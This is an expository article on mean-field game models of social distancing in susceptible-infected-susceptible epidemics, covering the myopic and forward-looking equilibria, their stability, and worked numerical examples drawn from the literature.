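# Mean-field epidemic games with social distancing: equilibria in susceptible-infected-susceptible models

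## The SIS epidemic model and the idea of a mean-field game

A mean-field epidemic game is a mathematical model of an infectious disease in a very large population whose members each decide how hard to try to avoid infection. It combines the older fields of mathematical epidemiology, which provides equations for the spread of an infection, and game theory, which describes what people do when each person's best choice depends on what everyone else chooses. In a social distancing game, people choose whether to give up some money, company or convenience to have fewer or safer contacts. The susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) version covers infections that leave no immunity, so people who recover can catch the disease again and face the same choice.

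Researchers use these games to work out how much distancing people would do out of self-interest alone, and how much infection would remain as a result. They cannot work out either from an ordinary epidemic model, because the modeller sets behaviour in advance as a fixed number.

### Infection without immunity

An SIS model divides a population into susceptible and infected people, and those who recover from infection become susceptible again. Hethcote (1989), in *Three Basic Epidemiological Models*, gives gonorrhoea, meningitis and streptococcal sore throat as diseases that fit this description, and Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision-making*, add the common cold and influenza. Including influenza is debatable, since Hethcote counts it among the diseases that spread through a population once and leave people immune. The better description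 probably depends on whether one is considering a single season or many years.

Write I for the prevalence, the share of the population infected at a given time. The remaining share, 1 − I, is susceptible. A single equation then describes the epidemic:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

The left-hand side is the rate at which prevalence changes. The term βI(1 − I) is the flow of new infections. The transmission rate β is the number of contacts an infected person makes per day that are close enough to pass on the infection, and a fraction 1 − I of those contacts are with susceptible people. A susceptible person's risk of infection per day is βI, the quantity that matters most once people start making choices. The last term, γI, is the flow of recoveries. The recovery rate is γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Huang and Zhu credit the equation to Kermack and McKendrick, whose work on epidemics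 dates from 1927.

The equation is simple because its assumptions are strong. The population has a constant size, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. People become infectious the moment they catch the disease, and their chance of recovering on a given day does not depend on how long they have been ill. Hethcote's version also includes births and deaths, but the solutions behave much the same without them.

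Now define the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ. It is the number of people whom one case infects, over the whole course of the infection, when everyone else is susceptible and behaves normally. Taking γI out of the right-hand side gives

dI/dt = γI[R0(1 − I) − 1]

and the long-run behaviour can be read off the bracket. The product R0(1 − I) is the number of people whom one case infects when a share I of the population already has the disease. If R0 is 1 or less, the bracket is negative at every positive prevalence and the infection dies out. If R0 is greater than 1, prevalence grows from any small beginning until R0(1 − I) = 1, at which point each case replaces itself exactly once. Solving for I gives the endemic equilibrium:

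I = 1 − 1/R0

Above that level the bracket turns negative and prevalence falls back. Hethcote solves the equation exactly by substituting 1/I for I, which makes it linear, and proves that when R0 is above 1, prevalence converges to 1 − 1/R0 from any positive starting value.

With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, an infection lasts ten days on average, R0 is 3, and the endemic prevalence is two thirds. If one person in a hundred is infected at the start, prevalence passes one third after about 21 days and 60 per cent after about 32, then slowly approaches two thirds. At that level, a susceptible person's risk of infection is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 per day. Prevalence stays constant, while each person alternates between healthy periods averaging five days and infections averaging ten.

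Endemic infections can vary with the seasons, as reported gonorrhoea cases in the United States did for decades. In Hethcote's model with a periodically varying β, prevalence settles into a repeating cycle when the average R0 is above 1. Like a constant endemic level, this long-run cycle does not depend on how the epidemic began.

### Why lasting immunity makes a different game

In a susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, people who recover are permanently immune. Hethcote shows that prevalence then rises to a single peak and falls to zero if R0 times the initial susceptible share exceeds 1; otherwise it only falls. With R0 = 3 and almost everybody susceptible at the start, the formulas give a peak prevalence of about 30 per cent, with about 6 per cent of people never infected. The epidemic ends because too few susceptible people remain to sustain it. Births can replenish the susceptible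 population and keep such a disease endemic, but there are too few births during a single outbreak to matter. In an SIS model, recoveries replenish the susceptible population, because people who recover can be infected again.

In an SIR epidemic, people have to decide when to distance, because the danger arrives, peaks and passes. Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, calculated that self-interested people would start distancing only part-way into an SIR epidemic and stop before it had fully died out. Under SIS dynamics, the early growth gives way to a long period in which a susceptible person's risk, costs and prospects stay the same from week to week. A sensible plan can then be a fixed rule that doesn't depend on time, so the steady state is the natural thing to study first.

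Hethcote's convergence proof assumes that the transmission rate does not depend on prevalence, so it does not show whether the epidemic settles down at all when people distance more as infection becomes more common.

### Adding a choice

Suppose that in each period, every susceptible person either goes out as normal or keeps their distance from others.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Prevalence | Share of the population infected at a given time |
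| β, γ | Transmission and recovery rates | Speed of infection at normal contact, and of recovery; in discrete time, probabilities per period |
| c | Cost of distancing | What a person gives up per period by keeping a distance |
| L | Loss from infection | How much worse off a person is for being infected: a fixed number, or one derived from future costs |
| α | Residual risk | Fraction of the normal infection risk left to a person who distances; 0 means perfect protection |
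| h | Going-out share | Fraction of susceptible people who do not distance |
| δ | Discount factor | Weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's |

(The literature has no common alphabet. Hethcote writes λ for the transmission rate and σ for R0, while Huang and Zhu use δ for recovery.)

A susceptible person who goes out runs the risk βI, and one who distances runs αβI. With a share h going out, the average risk is βI multiplied by h + α(1 − h), and the SIS equation becomes

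dI/dt = [h + α(1 − h)]βI(1 − I) − γI

If h stays constant, the factor in square brackets scales R0 down. If half of the susceptible people in the numerical case above distance with perfect protection (h = 0.5 and α = 0), the effective reproduction number drops from 3 to 1.5 and the endemic prevalence from two thirds to one third.

*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives a concrete version of the game, taken from Cui and Koeppl (2021). A susceptible person who distances cannot be infected, while one who goes out becomes infected with a probability proportional to I. An infected person recovers with a fixed probability each period. Each period of distancing carries a fixed penalty, and each period of infection carries a penalty of one unit. Infected people have no reason to distance, because it would add to their penalty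 without speeding up their recovery, so only susceptible people have a real decision to make.

Distancing is worthwhile only when the prevalence of infection, I, is high enough that the reduction in risk outweighs the burden of distancing. At the threshold, called the indifference prevalence, distancing and not distancing are equally good. But I itself depends on what people do, so the analysis must also account for how their choices change it.

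### Equilibrium when nobody matters individually

Game theory's standard solution to this kind of loop is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. It is hard to compute directly for a large population, because each person's prospects depend on who else is infected and on what everyone plans to do. With only 100 people, there are 2^100 possible patterns of infection. Roy, Singh and Narahari (2023), in *Recent Advances in Modeling and Control of Epidemics*, give this exponential growth as a main reason for using a mean-field approach. They add the more practical reason that people cannot use a policy that depends on the exact state of the population if they cannot observe that state.

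A mean-field game simplifies the problem by letting the number of players go to infinity. One person's behaviour then has no effect on the prevalence, much as one shopper has no effect on the price of bread. Chance also averages out, so prevalence follows a predictable path even though each individual's health remains random. Everyone can treat that path as given, and since all the players are alike, it is enough to solve the problem of one representative agent.

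A mean-field solver can save a lot of computing time. In a traffic-routing game with 50 drivers, Guo and Laurière needed about 120 seconds to run twenty updates of a solver that tracks every player, but less than a tenth of a second with a mean-field solver. The two solvers may not be equally accurate after the same number of updates.

A policy, which tells a person what to do in each state and at each time, is a mean-field Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

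- Optimality: given the course of the epidemic, no other policy would leave the representative agent better off.
- Consistency: that course of the epidemic is the one that results when everybody follows the policy.

Let J(π; I) be the expected payoff to one person who follows policy π while prevalence follows the path I, and let I^π be the path that arises when the whole population follows π. Then π* is an equilibrium if J(π*; I^π*) ≥ J(π; I^π*) for every alternative π. The path is the same on both sides of the inequality because a person who deviates changes only their own exposure and does not change prevalence.

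Prevalence determines the risk of going out, the risk determines how people behave, and their behaviour determines prevalence. In equilibrium, people's behaviour produces the same prevalence they are responding to. Suppose everyone always distances, with perfect protection. No one catches the disease, existing cases recover, and prevalence falls towards zero. Distancing is then a burden with no benefit, so any single person would do better to go out. If no one distances, prevalence settles at its full endemic level of 1 − 1/R0. Somebody will then want to stay at home if the risk is high enough to make distancing worthwhile. When neither extreme is an equilibrium, any equilibrium must involve some people distancing some of the time.

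Actual populations are finite, so the infinite game is useful only if it approximates them. Guo and Laurière prove that when enough players all use a mean-field equilibrium policy, none of them can gain more than a tiny amount by switching to another policy based on time and their own state. Their proof requires that the chances of moving between states do not depend on the rest of the population, but in an epidemic they do. For games in which players interact through the distribution of states, such as the SIS game, Guo and Laurière cite earlier results, including one by Cui and Koeppl. The epidemic equation is also an approximation, and Huang and Zhu point out that it is a poor one when the population is small or only a handful of people are infected. A real infection with three carriers may die out by chance, which cannot happen in the equation when R0 is above 1.

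### Protection that others enjoy

An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess and serve three years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

Distancing is similar, because a person who avoids infection also avoids passing it on. Economists call an effect on people who had no part in the decision an externality, and Reluga uses this term for the combined effect of distancing on transmission. In the numerical case, when half of the susceptible people distance, the daily risk to those who still go out falls from 0.2 to 0.1, although they have not changed their behavior and bear none of the cost of distancing. The people who distance weigh the cost c against only their own risk, which is the usual source of welfare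 losses in epidemic games.

When an infected person stays at home, only others benefit. In *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, Liu and Dayanıklı (2026) study an SIR game in which infected people's contacts affect transmission. Their simulations suggest that quarantining the infected matters more than restricting the susceptible.

Private and common interests sometimes coincide, however. Olson and Reluga (2026), in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*, analyse an infection from which nobody recovers, over a fixed period that ends with a perfect vaccine. In equilibrium, people mix freely at first and then all lock down until the vaccine arrives, and the date they choose is also the best one for the population. A plausible reason is that someone infected at the moment of lockdown does not pass the infection on, since everyone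 else is about to stop mixing too. Reluga also notes that distancing has external costs. People who stay at home contribute less to the economy on which others rely, and the basic games leave this out.

### Where the ideas came from

Two groups developed mean-field games independently. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions published their theory in 2006 and 2007. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, working on the control of large systems, arrived at the same idea in 2005 and 2006 under the name "Nash certainty equivalence". The term "mean field" comes from physics, where it means replacing the many interactions among particles with their average effect. Economists had already come close to the idea, with Jovanovic and Rosenthal studying dynamic games among a continuum of anonymous players in 1988.

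The social distancing game has a separate origin, which Liu and Dayanıklı trace to Reluga's 2010 paper. That paper treats an SIR epidemic as a population game and relies on the same premise, that one person's choice barely moves the average. Reluga acknowledges a related model by Chen, who published a discrete-time "public avoidance game" in 2012. Work on such games has multiplied since 2020, but Olson and Reluga consider the uniqueness of equilibria a basic question that is still unresolved for epidemic games in general.

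## Agents who weigh only the current risk of infection

One SIS game with myopic agents is simple enough to have a nearly complete solution. Each agent compares the present cost of distancing with the present risk of infection and ignores how the epidemic will develop. Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics*, found all the steady states of this game and determined when each one is stable. They use the term "protection", which includes masks as well as distancing, but the mathematics is the same for any measure that has a cost and cuts the risk by a fixed fraction.

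### The indifference prevalence

For a susceptible person, going out today means an expected loss of LβI, while distancing costs c + αLβI in total. The person does better by distancing when

L(1 − α)βI > c

The left-hand side is the expected loss that a day of distancing avoids. It grows in proportion to prevalence while the cost stays the same, so the two sides are equal at exactly one prevalence, the indifference prevalence Î:

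Î = c / [L(1 − α)β]

Only the ratio of c to L matters, so both can be measured in any common unit, such as money or days of discomfort. Î is higher when distancing is more burdensome or less effective, and lower when the infection is more harmful or more contagious. If Î is above 1, distancing is never worthwhile.

*Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation* (Theodorakopoulos, Le Boudec and Baras, 2010) had already used a threshold of this kind for people deciding whether to secure their devices against computer viruses. Its model assumes perfect protection and measures risk per encounter, so the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the cost of infection. The paper notes that these need not be the actual costs, since people act on the costs they perceive.

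### What infected people do

In Guo and Laurière's version of the game, infected people have no reason to distance, but in Satapathi and colleagues' version they do. Taking precautions lowers an infected person's payoff by a fixed amount, and not taking them lowers it by a larger fixed amount, perhaps because the authorities punish people who break quarantine or because carelessness makes the illness worse. All infected people therefore take precautions, whatever the prevalence. *Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics with Asymptomatic Infection* (Hota, Satapathi and Maitra, 2023) makes the same assumption and adds altruism, for example towards family members, as a possible reason.

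In the formulas above, β is therefore the transmission rate when infected people are careful and susceptible people are not. If infected people behaved in any other fixed way, only the value of β in the formulas would change.

### The possible steady states

At an equilibrium steady state, prevalence is constant and no susceptible person would gain by switching. If the infection persists, constant prevalence requires

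[h + α(1 − h)]β(1 − I) = γ

where h is the going-out share. There are four candidates:

- No infection: I = 0, with everybody going out.
- Infection with nobody distancing: I = 1 − γ/β. This is the ordinary endemic level, and it is positive only if γ < β. Call it I_none.
- Infection with everybody distancing: I = 1 − γ/(αβ). Call it I_all. It is positive only if γ < αβ, which means that the disease can sustain itself even though every susceptible person is distancing.
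- Infection with some people distancing: I = Î, because people who are free to choose will divide between two actions only if both are equally good.

For the last of these, substituting Î into the steady-state condition gives the share of susceptible people who go out:

h = [γ/(β(1 − Î)) − α] / (1 − α)

This lies strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when I_all < Î < I_none.

Satapathi and colleagues list one more state, in which nobody is infected and everybody distances. It arises because they assume that people change their behaviour by imitation, and if everybody distances, nobody is going out for others to imitate. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who went out would save c at no risk.

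### Which steady state is stable

A steady state is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. To check this, one needs a rule for how behaviour changes. Satapathi and colleagues use replicator dynamics, in which the better-paying action spreads among susceptible people:

dh/dt = h(1 − h)[c − L(1 − α)βI]

The square bracket is the advantage of going out over distancing. It is positive below Î and negative above it.

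Suppose nobody is distancing, prevalence is at I_none, and a few people try distancing. If I_none is below Î, distancing leaves them worse off and they stop. If I_none is above Î, they gain and others copy them, so the state is unstable. Now suppose everybody is distancing, prevalence is at I_all, and a few people start going out. If I_all is below Î, others copy them and the state is unstable. If I_all is above Î, they go back to distancing. The infection-free state is unstable whenever γ < β, because a few cases will then multiply.

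The mixed state is stable whenever it exists. If too many people go out, prevalence rises above Î, distancing becomes the better choice, and the share going out falls. To prove stability, Satapathi and colleagues linearize the two equations around the steady state. The sum of the eigenvalues is −γÎ/(1 − Î), which is negative, and their product is positive, so small disturbances die away, possibly with oscillations, depending on how fast people adjust.

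| Condition | Stable state | Stable prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| γ > β | No infection | 0 |
| γ < β and I_none < Î | Infection, nobody distancing | I_none |
| γ < β and I_all < Î < I_none | Infection, some distancing | Î |
| γ < αβ and Î < I_all | Infection, everybody distancing | I_all |

When I_all, Î and I_none are all positive, the stable prevalence is the middle value of the three. Distancing can move the endemic level anywhere between I_all, the level if everyone distances, and I_none, the level if no one does. People distance more when prevalence is above Î and less when it is below, which moves prevalence towards Î. If Î lies outside the range, prevalence stops at the nearer end.

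Hota and colleagues reach the same classification without an adjustment rule. They define a stationary Nash equilibrium as a state that meets the optimality and consistency conditions with constant prevalence. When the infection can persist even if everyone distances, each of the three endemic states is an equilibrium if and only if its own inequality holds. The inequalities are mutually exclusive, so there is at most one endemic equilibrium.

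*Coupled Evolutionary Behavioral and Disease Dynamics under Reinfection Risk* (Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues, 2022), a longer treatment of the game, shows that in every case except the mixed one, the population reaches the stable state even from a distant starting point, provided that some people are infected at the start and both kinds of behaviour are present. The argument relies on the fact that a cycle would have to surround an interior steady state, and these cases have none. It therefore doesn't carry over to the mixed case, which does have one.

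With perfect protection (α = 0), the infection cannot persist if everybody distances, so I_all drops out and the endemic prevalence is the smaller of Î and I_none. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues likewise show that their model has no steady state above the threshold, because everyone would protect themselves and there would be nobody left to infect. *Prospect Theory Based Individual Irrationality Modelling and Behavior Inducement in Pandemic Control* (2023) has the same two endemic outcomes for rational individuals: either everyone risks going out, or only some susceptible people do.

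### Why identical people act differently

In the mixed case, some susceptible people distance and others don't, even though they all face the same costs and risks. Prevalence can remain constant only at Î, because neither uniform choice can last. If they all distanced, prevalence would fall past Î toward I_all, and going out would then be better. If they all went out, it would rise past Î toward I_none, and distancing would then be better.

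At Î, a person is equally well off going out, distancing or choosing between the two at random. Because individual incentives favour neither choice, the epidemic equation determines how many people go out. Only one value of h keeps prevalence constant. Costs and benefits therefore determine the amount of infection, while the number of people who distance at that amount depends on the biology of the disease.

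Hota and colleagues interpret h as either the share of susceptible people who choose to go out or the probability that each susceptible person goes out. In a very large population, both interpretations give the same prevalence by the law of large numbers, but they differ in who falls ill. If the same people go out every day, they catch the disease more often than those who always distance, and in the model the benefit of not distancing exactly offsets their extra risk.

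### A worked example

Satapathi and colleagues illustrate the game with c = 1, L = 80, α = 0.5 and β = 0.15. Distancing then halves the risk of infection, and if the unit of time is a day, an infection is as bad as 80 days of distancing. The indifference prevalence is c/[L(1 − α)β] = 1/(80 × 0.5 × 0.15) = 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. They simulate four recovery rates, one for each kind of stable state.

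| γ | β/γ | Prevalence if nobody distances | Prevalence if everybody distances | Stable prevalence | Share of susceptible people distancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 1.15 | 13.3% | 0 | 13.3% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 0 | 16.7% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

At γ = 0.2, people recover in five days on average, too quickly for the infection to persist. At γ = 0.13 it persists, but prevalence is below the indifference level. The expected cost of going out is 1.6 a day, compared with 1.8 for distancing, so nobody distances and the outcome is the same as in a model without choice.

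At γ = 0.1, a third of the population would be infected if nobody distanced. That is twice the indifference prevalence, so some people distance, and prevalence settles at one sixth. The formula for h gives 0.6, so 60 per cent of susceptible people still go out. The average susceptible person's risk is therefore 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 times the normal risk. This reduces the effective transmission rate from 0.15 to 0.12, which confirms the prevalence of 1 − 0.1/0.12 = 1/6. Both actions then have a cost of 2 a day. Distancing halves prevalence, although only a third of the whole population is both susceptible and distancing.

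At γ = 0.05, an infection lasts 20 days on average. Everyone distances, yet a third of the population is infected. Going out would cost 4 a day and distancing costs 3, so people keep distancing even though it only partly prevents infection.

The mixed state can also arise when the infection would survive even if everybody distanced. At γ = 0.07, the three candidate infection levels are 6.7 per cent if everybody distances, 16.7 per cent if people are indifferent between distancing and not, and 53.3 per cent if nobody distances. The middle level is again the stable one, and 88 per cent of susceptible people distance there.

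Satapathi and colleagues also vary γ continuously to find its bifurcations, the values at which steady states appear, disappear or change stability. Three affect the outcome in this example. As γ rises, distancing changes from universal to partial at 0.0625 and from partial to none at 0.125, and the infection disappears at 0.15. At each of these values two steady states meet and exchange stability (a transcritical bifurcation), so prevalence changes without a jump. A fourth, at γ = αβ = 0.075, involves two states that are unstable on both sides of it, so it does not affect where the population ends up.

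Stable prevalence does not change as the recovery rate γ rises from 0.0625 to 0.125. Over this range the share of people going out is 16γ − 1, so it rises from zero to one. A treatment that shortened the illness from 16 days to 8 would leave just as many people infected at any one time, because people would respond by giving up distancing. Satapathi and colleagues remark in their longer account that prevalence falls as the recovery rate rises, but under their formula this is true only outside this mixed range.

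They also recommend making better protection available, and the formulas support this recommendation. When γ = 0.05, everybody distances and a third of the population is infected. If distancing gave perfect protection at the same cost, the indifference prevalence would be 1/12 and the infection would settle at that level (8.3 per cent), even though 36 per cent of susceptible people would now go out. Prevalence would fall no further, because nobody would distance at lower levels. As long as γ < β and distancing has any cost, myopic people do not eradicate the disease.

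### How much depends on infected people

Satapathi and colleagues set the transmission rate from infected people who take no precautions at 0.3, twice the rate from those who do. If infected people in the example never took precautions, β would be 0.3. At γ = 0.1, the indifference prevalence would then fall to 1/12. All susceptible people would distance, far more than before, and the infected share of the population would double from one sixth to a third. A forecast from this model would therefore need good information about how infected people behave.

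The basic model also requires infected people to know that they are infected, which Hota (2025) lists as one of its restrictions in *Interplay of Strategic Decision Making and Spread of Epidemics*. Hota and colleagues drop this requirement in their 2023 paper. Each person instead receives a signal, for example from a smartphone app, that always warns infected people but also falsely warns some susceptible people.

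False warnings can reduce or increase infection, depending on the cost of protection. In one example, infection brings a loss of 80, protection costs 15, and infected people who take no precautions face an expected penalty of 22. If everybody knows their true status, no susceptible person takes precautions and 60 per cent of the population is infected. If a fifth of susceptible people receive false warnings, those people take precautions and the model gives a prevalence of 55 per cent. But when protection costs 21.85, just below the penalty, prevalence rises to 69 per cent. Someone who receives a warning then has about an 8 per cent chance of being healthy, which is enough to make ignoring the warning the better choice, so infected people ignore their warnings too.

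### What a fixed loss leaves out

Satapathi and colleagues let L represent the perceived severity of the disease or the expected economic loss over the whole illness, among other things, and take its value as given. The harm done by an error in L depends on which equilibrium the population is in. In the example with γ = 0.05, everybody distances when L is above 40, and prevalence is one third whether L is 50 or 500. With γ = 0.13, nobody distances when L is below 100. But in the mixed equilibrium, prevalence is inversely proportional to L. If people at γ = 0.1 thought infection was twice as bad, so that L was 160, prevalence would halve to 8.3 per cent.

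Keeping L fixed while other parameters change is harder to justify. An illness of 20 days is presumably worse than one of 5 days, yet the analysis of γ uses the same L for both. If each day of illness adds 8 to L, then L = 8/γ, which is still 80 at γ = 0.1. The four recovery rates in the table then lead to the same prevalence and distancing as before. But the mixed range of γ now runs from about 0.067 to 0.12, and prevalence within it rises from 11 to 20 per cent as recovery gets faster. A shorter illness is less frightening, so people tolerate a higher risk of catching it. Fixing L makes prevalence constant in the mixed range, which hides a case where better treatment leads to more infection.

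A fixed L also leaves out the fact that people who avoid infection today remain susceptible and may be infected next week. Because distancing today may only postpone infection, the true loss from infection depends on future prevalence, which depends on what everyone else will do. This effect is small if the average time to infection is much longer than an illness. At γ = 0.1, however, a susceptible person who always goes out stays healthy for 40 days on average, only four times the ten days of illness that follow.

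In a single steady state, prevalence is constant, so the loss from infection is also constant, however complicated its origin. If L is set equal to that loss, myopic people will behave exactly as far-sighted people would. This is somewhat reassuring about studies that keep L fixed to make the rest of the game richer. Satapathi and Hota (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics*, use a fixed L to show that people with more contacts start to protect themselves at a lower level of infection. Maitra, Hota and Srivastava (2025), in *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption*, use one for a disease with two strains. The equivalence is less helpful for comparing steady states, since the right L may differ between them.

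While prevalence is changing, the true loss from infection changes too. The available comparisons of myopic and far-sighted people come from models in which recovery brings immunity, so they are only indirect evidence about SIS epidemics. *Time-varying Cost of Distancing* (2022) extends an SIR model to far-sighted people and concludes that myopia was not the main cause of its results. *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (2020), which treats myopia as the limiting case of extreme impatience, also finds that its main results hold when people look ahead. But the effective cost of infection is then lower than the fixed cost, because someone who avoids infection now may still be infected later. Its model has a unique equilibrium when people are myopic, but may have several or none when they are forward-looking.

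## Agents who look ahead: the value of staying healthy

In the myopic game, the loss from infection, L, is fixed in advance. People who look ahead have to calculate it, and good health is worth less to them if they are likely to lose it soon or have to stay at home to keep it. L and everyone's behavior therefore depend on each other.

The two-action SIS game in Guo and Laurière's monograph is small enough to show how this works. Cui and Koeppl (2021) originally used it to test their algorithms in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

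### The game, period by period

In this game distancing gives perfect protection, and only susceptible people have a real choice. An infected person loses 1 per period, so c is the burden of one period of distancing relative to that of one period of illness.

Let V_S(t) be the best total payoff that a person who is susceptible in period t can expect from then on, and V_I(t) the same for an infected person. Each value is the sum of today's payoff and the value of tomorrow's state, weighted by the discount factor δ. This relationship is known as a Bellman equation:

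V_S(t) = max{−c + δV_S(t+1), δ[(1 − βI(t))V_S(t+1) + βI(t)V_I(t+1)]}

V_I(t) = −1 + δ[γV_S(t+1) + (1 − γ)V_I(t+1)]

The two terms inside the maximum are the payoffs from distancing and from going out. The loss from infection is the difference between the two values, L(t) = V_S(t) − V_I(t). A susceptible person does better by distancing when

δβI(t)L(t+1) > c

This is the myopic rule for perfect protection, except that L can now vary over time and the person discounts it by one period. Subtracting the second Bellman equation from the first gives an equation for L alone:

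L(t) = 1 − min{c, δβI(t)L(t+1)} + δ(1 − γ)L(t+1)

The 1 is the loss from being ill this period. The second term is what a healthy person loses in the same period, either by distancing or by risking infection. The last term is the loss that remains if the infected person has not recovered by the next period.

Prevalence follows the forward equation

I(t+1) = (1 − γ)I(t) + h(t)βI(t)(1 − I(t))

where h(t) is the going-out share in period t. The equation for L runs backwards, because today's loss depends on tomorrow's, while the equation for I runs forwards from the initial number of cases. A mean-field Nash equilibrium is a pair of paths that satisfies both, with h(t) equal to 1 when going out is better, 0 when distancing is better, and anything in between when the two are equally good.

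### Deriving the steady state

Both works solve the game numerically over a fixed number of periods without discounting. If the game has no final date and δ is below 1, the steady state can be found by hand. Guo and Laurière note that, under suitable conditions, a person who faces constant risks has an optimal policy that is also constant over time, so the time index can be dropped.

Suppose that the infection persists and some susceptible people distance while others go out. Both actions must then be equally good:

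δβIL = c

The minimum in the equation for L is therefore c, which leaves

L = 1 − c + δ(1 − γ)L

and solving for L gives

L = (1 − c)/(1 − δ + δγ)

Putting this back into the indifference condition gives the indifference prevalence:

Î = c(1 − δ + δγ)/[δβ(1 − c)]

Finally, prevalence is constant when new infections, hβI(1 − I), equal recoveries, γI. The going-out share is therefore

h = γ/[β(1 − Î)]

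This solution makes sense only if h is no greater than 1, which requires Î to be no higher than the ordinary endemic level, 1 − 1/R0. In terms of the cost of distancing, the condition for some people to distance is

c < δ(β − γ)/(1 − δ + δβ)

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches 1 − 1/R0. If the cost is above the limit, nobody distances and prevalence is the same as in a model without choice. As in the myopic game with perfect protection, universal distancing cannot be an endemic steady state.

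The same threshold follows from comparing two strategies when prevalence is constant and δ is close to 1. Someone who always distances, once healthy, loses c in every period. Someone who always goes out alternates between healthy spells averaging 1/(βI) periods and illnesses averaging 1/γ periods, and so is ill for a fraction βI/(βI + γ) of the time. Since an ill person loses 1 per period, the two strategies are equally good when this fraction equals c. Solving for I gives cγ/[β(1 − c)], which is the formula for Î with δ = 1.

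This comparison also explains the limit on c. If nobody distances, each person is ill for a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the time. When c is greater than this fraction, distancing for life is worse than being infected repeatedly.

### Why health is worth less when it must be guarded

For a patient person, the formula gives a loss from infection of (1 − c)/γ. An illness lasts 1/γ periods on average, and a sick person loses 1 in each period. At the indifference prevalence, a healthy person also loses c per period, either by distancing or through an equally large expected loss from going out. Infection therefore increases the loss by only 1 − c per period, which is why the total is (1 − c)/γ rather than 1/γ.

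If distancing is almost as unpleasant as the illness, c is close to 1 and there is little reason to avoid infection. If distancing hardly bothers a healthy person, L is close to the full harm of the illness.

A higher cost of distancing therefore makes people tolerate more infection, both because distancing is less attractive, as in the myopic game, and because the health it protects is worth less. With a fixed L, doubling c doubles the indifference prevalence Î. When agents look ahead, Î is proportional to c/(1 − c), so doubling c from 0.25 to 0.5 triples it.

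When nobody distances, the healthy person's loss equals the risk of infection. The equation for L then gives 1/(1 − δ + δβ), or 1/β for a very patient person. This is also less than 1/γ, because someone who escapes infection today will probably be infected soon anyway.

### The benchmark example

Cui and Koeppl set β = 0.9² = 0.81, so someone who goes out becomes infected with probability 0.81 times the prevalence. The recovery probability is 0.3 per period, so an illness lasts 3.3 periods on average and R0 is 0.81/0.3 = 2.7. Distancing lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 per period.

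With δ close to 1, the loss from infection is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, half the full cost of an average illness. Susceptible people are indifferent between going out and distancing when prevalence is 0.3/0.81, or 37 per cent. If nobody distanced, prevalence would be 63 per cent. At 37 per cent, a susceptible person who goes out has a 30 per cent chance of infection, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5, which equals the cost of distancing. The share of susceptible people who go out is 0.3/(0.81 × 0.63) = 0.59, so about 41 per cent distance at any one time.

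Less patient people distance less, because most of the harm from an infection lies in later periods:

| Discount factor δ | Loss from infection L | Steady-state prevalence | Share of susceptible people distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 1.67 | 37% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 1.63 | 38% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 1.49 | 44% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 63% | 0 |

Agents don't distance at all when δ is below about 0.83, which is extreme impatience if a period is a day. Even someone with δ = 0.99 behaves almost like a perfectly patient person, despite giving a payoff a year away less than 3 per cent of the weight of a payoff today. For short illnesses, the exact discount factor matters little as long as it is close to 1.

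The cost of distancing matters much more. Cui and Koeppl, who chose their numbers to test algorithms, set it at 0.5, which makes two days of distancing as bad as one day of illness. This might suit a mild infection or a very strict form of distancing. If the cost were 0.05, prevalence would settle at about 2 per cent, with 62 per cent of susceptible people distancing.

### The equations in continuous time

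Much of the literature uses continuous time, in which people can change their behaviour at any moment and β and γ are rates instead of probabilities. Cho (2020), in *Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing*, derives the value equations for an SIR epidemic by a method that works equally well for SIS. Write the Bellman equation for a very short interval dt, replace V(t + dt) with V(t) + (dV/dt)dt, and keep only the terms proportional to dt. For the two-action SIS game with discount rate ρ, this gives

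−dV_S/dt = −min{c, βIL} − ρV_S

−dV_I/dt = −1 + γL − ρV_I

These are the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations of the game. Subtracting one from the other gives

dL/dt = (ρ + γ)L + min{c, βIL} − 1

The other half of the game is a Kolmogorov equation, which describes how the probabilities of a random process change over time. Let p be the probability that a particular person is infected, and let e be that person's probability of going out when susceptible. Then

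dp/dt = eβI(1 − p) − γp

The person can choose e but not I. Roy and colleagues write equations of this kind for one individual whose behaviour may differ from everyone else's. If everybody follows the same policy and starts with the same probability of infection, p equals I by the law of large numbers, and the equation becomes the ordinary epidemic equation with h in place of e. This is the consistency condition of the mean-field game.

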